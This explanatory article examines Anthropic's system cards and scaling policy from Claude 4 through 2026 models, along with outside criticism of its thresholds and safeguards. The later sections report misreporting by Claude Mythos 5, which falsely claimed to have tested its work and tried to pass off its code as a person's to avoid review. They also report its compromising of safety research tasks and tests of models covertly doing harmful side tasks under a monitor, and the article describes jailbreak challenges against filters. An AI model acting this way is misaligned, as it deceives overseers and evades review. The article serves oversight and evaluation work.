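Some of the information Stein-Perlman wanted may have been too dangerous to publish. Anthropic withheld some biological thresholds and results because it considered them sensitive, but shared its complete assessment with the outside organisations that tested the models. The American and British government institutes tested Opus 4 before its release and were to receive a minimally redacted copy of the capabilities report.

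The need for secrecy explains only part of the problem, though. Ho and Berg accepted that publishing a grading rubric might help an attacker, but doubted that publishing the range of possible scores would. It is also not obvious that naming the tests Anthropic had relied on for Sonnet 4 would have been dangerous.

Ho and Berg were otherwise more favourable to Anthropic than Stein-Perlman was. They compared eight companies and found that Anthropic had reported the most, with ten kinds of biological test for Opus 4 against four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. None of the tests from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta had a clear risk threshold. Stein-Perlman could find so many faults in Anthropic's thresholds partly because Anthropic published them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a human uplift trial for only one of seven companies, Anthropic.

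Ho and Berg also judged that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3 for Opus 4, because existing tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could help amateurs make biological weapons but could not rule it out either. This reasoning supports the decision on Opus 4 but not the one on Sonnet 4. If the tests are too weak to rule out the danger for Opus 4, Anthropic needs to explain why they were good enough for Sonnet 4.

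Noosphere89, the commenter who defended the high thresholds, also couldn't understand why Anthropic had considered one model possibly dangerous and not the other. The red-teaming suggests that the models differed in degree, which could justify different decisions. But if the tests are nearly worthless, as he thought, they can't rule out danger in either model, and Anthropic's policy would then have required ASL-3 for both.

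Anthropic staff do not appear to have replied publicly to Stein-Perlman's criticisms of the Claude 4 card. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Anthropic team that reviews the company's capability reports, wrote that the ASL-4 thresholds were "clearly specified" and that Anthropic had tested Opus 4 against them. But he was speaking for himself and answering a different critic's article, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, which said that Anthropic had failed to define ASL-4 as promised. That charge was unrelated to whether the results for Sonnet 4 ruled out ASL-3.

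The closest thing to a reply is Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?*, published in September 2025. It does not mention Stein-Perlman or explain the thresholds. It reports that people using the Claude 4 models, "especially Claude Opus 4", scored much higher than the control group and made substantially fewer critical errors. So Anthropic was now presenting Sonnet 4's results as part of the evidence for taking the risk seriously, while its strongest filters still covered only the Opus 4 models.

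Anthropic also described a 2024 laboratory experiment in which some of the eight participants had Claude and the others had only the internet. It found no sign that Claude helped, but everyone did surprisingly well at the tasks. The experiment proves little because it was so small and the procedures were fairly basic. If larger studies also find that people do this well, however, lack of practical laboratory skill protects the public less than many people assume, and high thresholds for written tests become harder to defend. Anthropic was helping to fund a larger study.

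### The cyber results

Anthropic believed that neither model had "catastrophically risky capabilities" in hacking. Since the RSP had no cyber threshold, this conclusion did not affect the models' safety levels. Stein-Perlman objected that Anthropic's reasoning was "very unclear".

Anthropic gave the models practice hacking problems and up to 30 attempts at each.

| Type of problem | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
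|---|---|---|
| Websites | 11 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Cryptography | 7 of 22 | 8 of 22 |
| Taking control of remote software | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Reverse-engineering programs | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Networks of several machines | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Anthropic treated the network problems as one of two key indicators of catastrophic risk. It wrote that they resembled real networks closely enough to make "any success significant". Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved none of the four, and Opus 4 solved two. Anthropic said this was the first time a Claude model had solved a network problem without special assistance, and considered the result within expectations. It did not say how many solved problems would have changed its conclusion.

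The other key indicator was a set of three simulated networks, each with 25 to 50 machines, which Anthropic developed with Carnegie Mellon University. The models attacked them using specialised hacking software. Anthropic called these the most realistic assessment of the risk, but its only published result for Opus 4 was that the model "achieved generally higher performance than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on all three ranges". Stein-Perlman pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already passed two of the three. Anthropic did not say whether Opus 4 passed two or all three, and it did not test Sonnet 4 on them.

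This is probably Stein-Perlman's strongest criticism of the card. The biological results came with thresholds that readers could dispute, and Anthropic could cite secrecy for what it left out. But it gave no such reason for omitting the scores on the simulated networks, although it published scores for much less important tests.

Anthropic argued that a model would probably need to solve the remote-software problems consistently before it could help much with real attacks, an argument Stein-Perlman noted in a footnote. Opus 4 solved five of the nine problems, with 30 attempts at each, which is not consistent. This is a reasonable basis for thinking that Opus 4 was not yet very dangerous, though Anthropic did not say what success rate would count as consistent.

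Another reader of the post, sanxiyn, thought Anthropic had underestimated its models by testing them badly. He wrote that Sonnet 4 could find previously unknown security flaws and that he and his colleagues were disclosing some. He gave no details. Finding a flaw is only one step in a serious attack, but tests on the simulated networks could have shown whether Sonnet 4 could carry out the other steps.

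## August 2025 to December 2026: claims about safeguards, and later system cards

When Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, it went from claiming that its most capable model lacked dangerous biological abilities to claiming that its safeguards would stop people from misusing such abilities. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon made similar claims about their models, and on 27 August 2025 Stein-Perlman assessed all four companies in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*.

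Stein-Perlman also added a small scorecard to AI Safety Claims Analysis. He warned that security and preventing misalignment (models pursuing goals of their own) were more important and much harder than preventing misuse.

A company that relies on safeguards has to stop people from misusing the model through its service and from stealing the weights, because a thief could run the model without the safeguards. Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic had done fairly well on misuse, but he doubted its claims about theft.

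### Protection against misuse

Stein-Perlman wrote that OpenAI "and especially Anthropic" had published a reasonable plan and decent evidence that their safeguards were "pretty robust". He did not think this amounted to a full safety case, meaning a complete argument that the model is safe to release.

Most of the evidence is in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). Anthropic took the RSP's requirement to withstand persistent misuse to mean that it had to put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, and acknowledged that stricter readings were possible. It relied mainly on the new set of filters and was most concerned about a "universal jailbreak", a way of prompting the model that gets past the safeguards on nearly any question in a field.

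Anthropic challenged the public to get answers to eight forbidden questions. Of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first question, only four got answers to all eight, and they needed about 50 hours on average. The answers were usually less detailed than those of an unprotected model.

These results are good, but they come from earlier filters that Anthropic had trained on chemical weapons questions. The filters on Opus 4 covered biological weapons, were smaller, and had to block fewer legitimate requests. Anthropic admitted that they might be less robust. A near-final version blocked 98.3% of the attacks that had succeeded in an earlier round of testing, compared with 93.1% for the older system. This is more reassuring about known attacks than about new ones.

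Anthropic expected that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available "for 1 day out of 5–10, or less", which at the upper end is about six days a month. It did not show how it reached that estimate.

Whether that is acceptable depends on how long an attacker needs the model. Anthropic assumed that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so an occasional day of access would not be enough. It acknowledged that someone might get a good plan quickly and carry it out without further help, but considered this less likely. Its uplift trial gives some reason for concern, since people using Opus 4 wrote much better plans than the control group within two days. Writing a plan is much easier than carrying one out, so Anthropic may still be right. But its safety claim depends heavily on the assumption that attackers need prolonged access, and it kept the details of its threat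 models private.

### Protection against theft

Anthropic said its security met the ASL-3 standard. Stein-Perlman thought this would be adequate for the models of the time if the claim was true. He objected that Anthropic had excluded many of its own staff from the list of attackers it had to stop just before the standard applied.

The RSP's version history confirms the timing. Until May 2025, the ASL-3 security standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May, Anthropic extended the exclusion to every "sophisticated" insider, which it defined as anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard still required Anthropic to protect the weights from other employees. Anthropic announced ASL-3 eight days later, on 22 May, according to *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety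 Rules* (Crouse, 2025).

Stein-Perlman wrote that Anthropic "presumably" made the change because it could not meet the old standard. Anthropic gave a different explanation. It argued that the biological danger comes from large numbers of people having an unprotected model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It concluded that the few employees who might be able to steal the weights made little difference to the risk. For AI R&D-4, it was worried about a model sabotaging the company from within, which does not require theft.

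The first part of this explanation doesn't account for a thief publishing the model, which would give large numbers of people an unprotected copy. This was why Stein-Perlman wanted strong protection against criminals. Anthropic considered the possibility in its safeguards report and called it unlikely, partly because the thief would have to share the model without Anthropic noticing and shutting it down. But it is hard to see how Anthropic could withdraw files that had already spread widely.

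Stein-Perlman also argued that a company vulnerable to many insiders is vulnerable to many outsiders, because outsiders can hack an insider. Anthropic's access controls partly addressed this. When it activated ASL-3, the company said that an employee who wants access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and that the permission then expires. A hacker who takes over one account would still need that approval, so the weights were not open to any one insider even though the standard did not cover insiders.

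Anthropic had also begun to limit how fast data could leave its secure systems, which makes it harder to copy a very large model unnoticed. But it called these limits preliminary, and it was still working to reduce the exceptions to its controls. The measures probably made theft by an insider considerably harder, though Anthropic did not claim that they would prevent it.

Stein-Perlman was more worried about future models. If a thief could immediately steal an AI that greatly speeds up AI research, its developer could not slow down for safety without risking being overtaken. In the RSP at the time, Anthropic promised that ASL-4 security would protect against states, and it was the only one of the four companies to say it wanted this. He did not find the promise credible without a more detailed plan. He expected companies to abandon their most expensive security plans.

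### The end of the site's upkeep

Stein-Perlman's work on these questions seems to have ended soon afterwards. On a copy of the AI Lab Watch home page, he says he stopped maintaining "this website" in September 2025 and might return to it or hand it over. He doesn't mention AI Safety Claims Analysis there, so that notice doesn't show when he stopped updating that site, but he had already warned in the August post that parts of it were out of date. The later posts listed on his forum profile, from October and December 2025, are about political donations and taxes.

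### Claude Opus 4.5 and the new policy

In the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic warned that it was becoming harder to rule out the AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to do an entry-level researcher's whole job. Anthropic wrote that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like", but it decided that Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold.

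Anthropic had promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it did so for Opus 4.6. The report covered much of the same material as the written case that the RSP required at AI R&D-4, so a mistaken capability determination would have mattered less.

Two weeks after publishing that report, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Under the old RSP, it had committed to keeping the risks of its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) therefore separates the safeguards the company plans for itself from the stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

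thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. The old promises did have an exception, though. Stein-Perlman had pointed out in August 2025 that Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* was more favourable, on balance, because its authors preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not keep.

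Stein-Perlman's prediction about security was largely right. Protection against strong state attackers is now one of the industry recommendations. Anthropic itself promises ambitious research into achieving such security, but no longer promises to have it before its models reach a particular level.

The thresholds also changed. The cards now use the labels CB-1 and CB-2, where CB stands for chemical and biological.

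- CB-1 is close to the old CBRN-3. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons.
- CB-2 concerns new weapons that could cause a catastrophe comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.
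- The threshold for automated research now requires a model to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of AI.

There is no longer a threshold for replacing a single junior researcher. A separate category covers misaligned models with extensive access to important systems, and it can apply much earlier than the threshold for automated research.

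AI Safety Levels are now mainly names for safeguards that Anthropic already uses. For future models, Anthropic wants developers to make "a strong argument" that the risk is low. This resembles what Stein-Perlman wanted from the system cards, but Anthropic's policy still does not specify which test results would show that a model had crossed a threshold.

Anthropic now also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that must explain its reasoning as well as its test results. It must let an outside reviewer examine the reasoning if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information readers would need. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. A reviewer would see an almost complete version of the report and could publicly disagree with it. This would be a much better check than outsiders can make by reading the system cards, but Anthropic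 decides whether a model has crossed the threshold that makes a review compulsory. GovAI found the reports valuable but noted that they still relied largely on self-reporting.

### Later capability determinations

The table shows how Anthropic justified some of its decisions in 2026. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 is for the public and has extra filters, while Mythos 5 is for a small group of trusted partners.

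| Model | Anthropic's decision | Main reasons it gave | What it compared the model with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | "does not cross" AI R&D-4 | Partly subjective assessments, supplemented by a sabotage report | An entry-level researcher |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June): weapons | Treats it as CB-1; "does not cross the threshold" for CB-2 | Automated tests and tests run by people | Scarce human experts |
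| Claude Mythos 5 (June): AI research | "well below the capability level of our human engineers" | Its mistakes at work, the trend in its abilities and outside tests by METR | Anthropic's engineers |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (September) | Treats it as CB-1; below the higher thresholds | Less capable than Claude Opus 5.5 on most tests | Other Claude models |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (October) | Treats it as CB-1; below the higher thresholds | Less capable than Claude Opus 5 on most tests | Other Claude models |

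The biggest change since Claude 4 is that Anthropic no longer tries to show that these models are too weak to help a novice. Sonnet 4 did not have the new filters, but by October 2026 even Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small, fast model, had filters for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic therefore needs good evidence that the filters work instead of a rule-out threshold for CB-1.

The difficult decision is now about CB-2. Anthropic called its conclusion on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This is compatible with its conclusion, because significant help is not the same as replacing a leading specialist. But the old CBRN-4 threshold was about substantially helping moderately resourced state programmes, and Mythos 5 might have been harder to clear under that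 wording.

Anthropic had revised the CB-2 threshold on 26 May, two weeks before it published the card, saying that the new wording better matched the danger it was worried about. The timing resembles that of the insider exclusion, though it does not show that Anthropic made the threshold easier to stay below. Anthropic still gave Fable 5 additional biology and chemistry filters, much as its policy would require for a CB-2 model.

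In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic separates the automated tests relevant to CB-1 from those relevant to CB-2, which makes their purposes clearer. The section on AI research gives five examples of the model falling short of human researchers. In one, the model falsely said it had tested its work from start to finish. In another, it tried to pass off its code as a person's to avoid a second review. Like the survey of researchers for Opus 4, these examples are evidence about real work, so they are easier to relate to the threshold than a score on a short programming problem. However, Anthropic chose the examples, and a few mistakes don't show how often the model would succeed.

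METR's tests gave results consistent with Anthropic's conclusion on AI research. The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model's hacking abilities and tried to get past its cyber safeguards. It concluded that breaking these safeguards was extremely difficult but not impossible. The policy still has no cyber threshold, but Anthropic's argument about hacking has changed in the same way as its argument about biology. For the public model, Anthropic relies on filters that detect hacking requests and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

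For its smaller models, Anthropic relies mostly on comparisons with stronger ones. On its Transparency Hub, where it summarises its system cards, Anthropic (2026) reasoned that Opus 5.5 had not reached the higher thresholds and that Sonnet 5.5 was generally less capable, "so the same conclusion applies to Sonnet 5.5". Stein-Perlman had objected to a similar comparison between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but Anthropic had not been able to show that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Comparison with a model below the threshold is sound if the decision on that model is correct and the weaker model has no relevant ability that the stronger one lacks.

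Haiku 5.5 shows why the second condition needs checking. Anthropic gave it only automated tests for weapons risks, because it was not one of the most capable models. Yet in part of one test, it beat both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Anthropic explained that the model struggled with longer research tasks and with using its predictions to design new sequences, so it could not do much of an expert's job. Stein-Perlman had asked for this kind of explanation of why a high score need not mean danger.

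Comparisons also repeat any mistake in the original assessment. In July 2026, Anthropic cited Fable 5's "very low" alignment risk when it assessed Claude Opus 5. The next month, Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

Alignment now matters much more to Anthropic's safety claims than it did in 2025, when the company said those claims did not depend on its alignment tests. One of the newer tests measures whether a model can secretly carry out a harmful side task while an automated monitor watches. On one version, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time when the monitor could not read its reasoning, compared with 49% for Opus 5.5. Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 almost never succeeded when the monitor could read their reasoning. The monitor's access to a model's reasoning is therefore an important safeguard.

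### What outsiders could verify

Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research centre, compared the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, without testing the models themselves. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, partly because Anthropic had used private testing software or very large amounts of computing power. Such reproducibility problems were common across the industry. Anthropic gave more information than the other two companies on how its models compared with competitors' and on whether test answers had got into the training data, although it had stopped disclosing some details about the latter.

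The Simula researchers also thought that Anthropic had played down bad results. The British institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, and Anthropic reported this under a reassuring headline. Simula's summary does not give the rates, so the increase could be from a very low level. The summary also says that the model had become worse at resisting prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. It does not mention that Anthropic had reported the best result yet on one outside test of this resistance.

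STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests published in August 2025, is closer to Stein-Perlman's questions. It covers, among other things, how developers elicited the model's abilities, how well people did on the same test and how developers interpreted the result. The comparison of model reports that found too little detail about elicitation for Claude 4 used this standard. Anthropic's online summaries for Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 would not meet it, since they give no human baselines or numbers of attempts for the weapons tests, though such details belong in the full cards.

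Simula's last criticism concerned a safeguard that made Fable 5 worse at some advanced tasks without explicit notice to users. Anthropic had designed it to avoid helping competitors develop frontier models. The card's changelog shows that by 11 June, two days after publishing the card, Anthropic had replaced the safeguard with one that switches to an Opus model.
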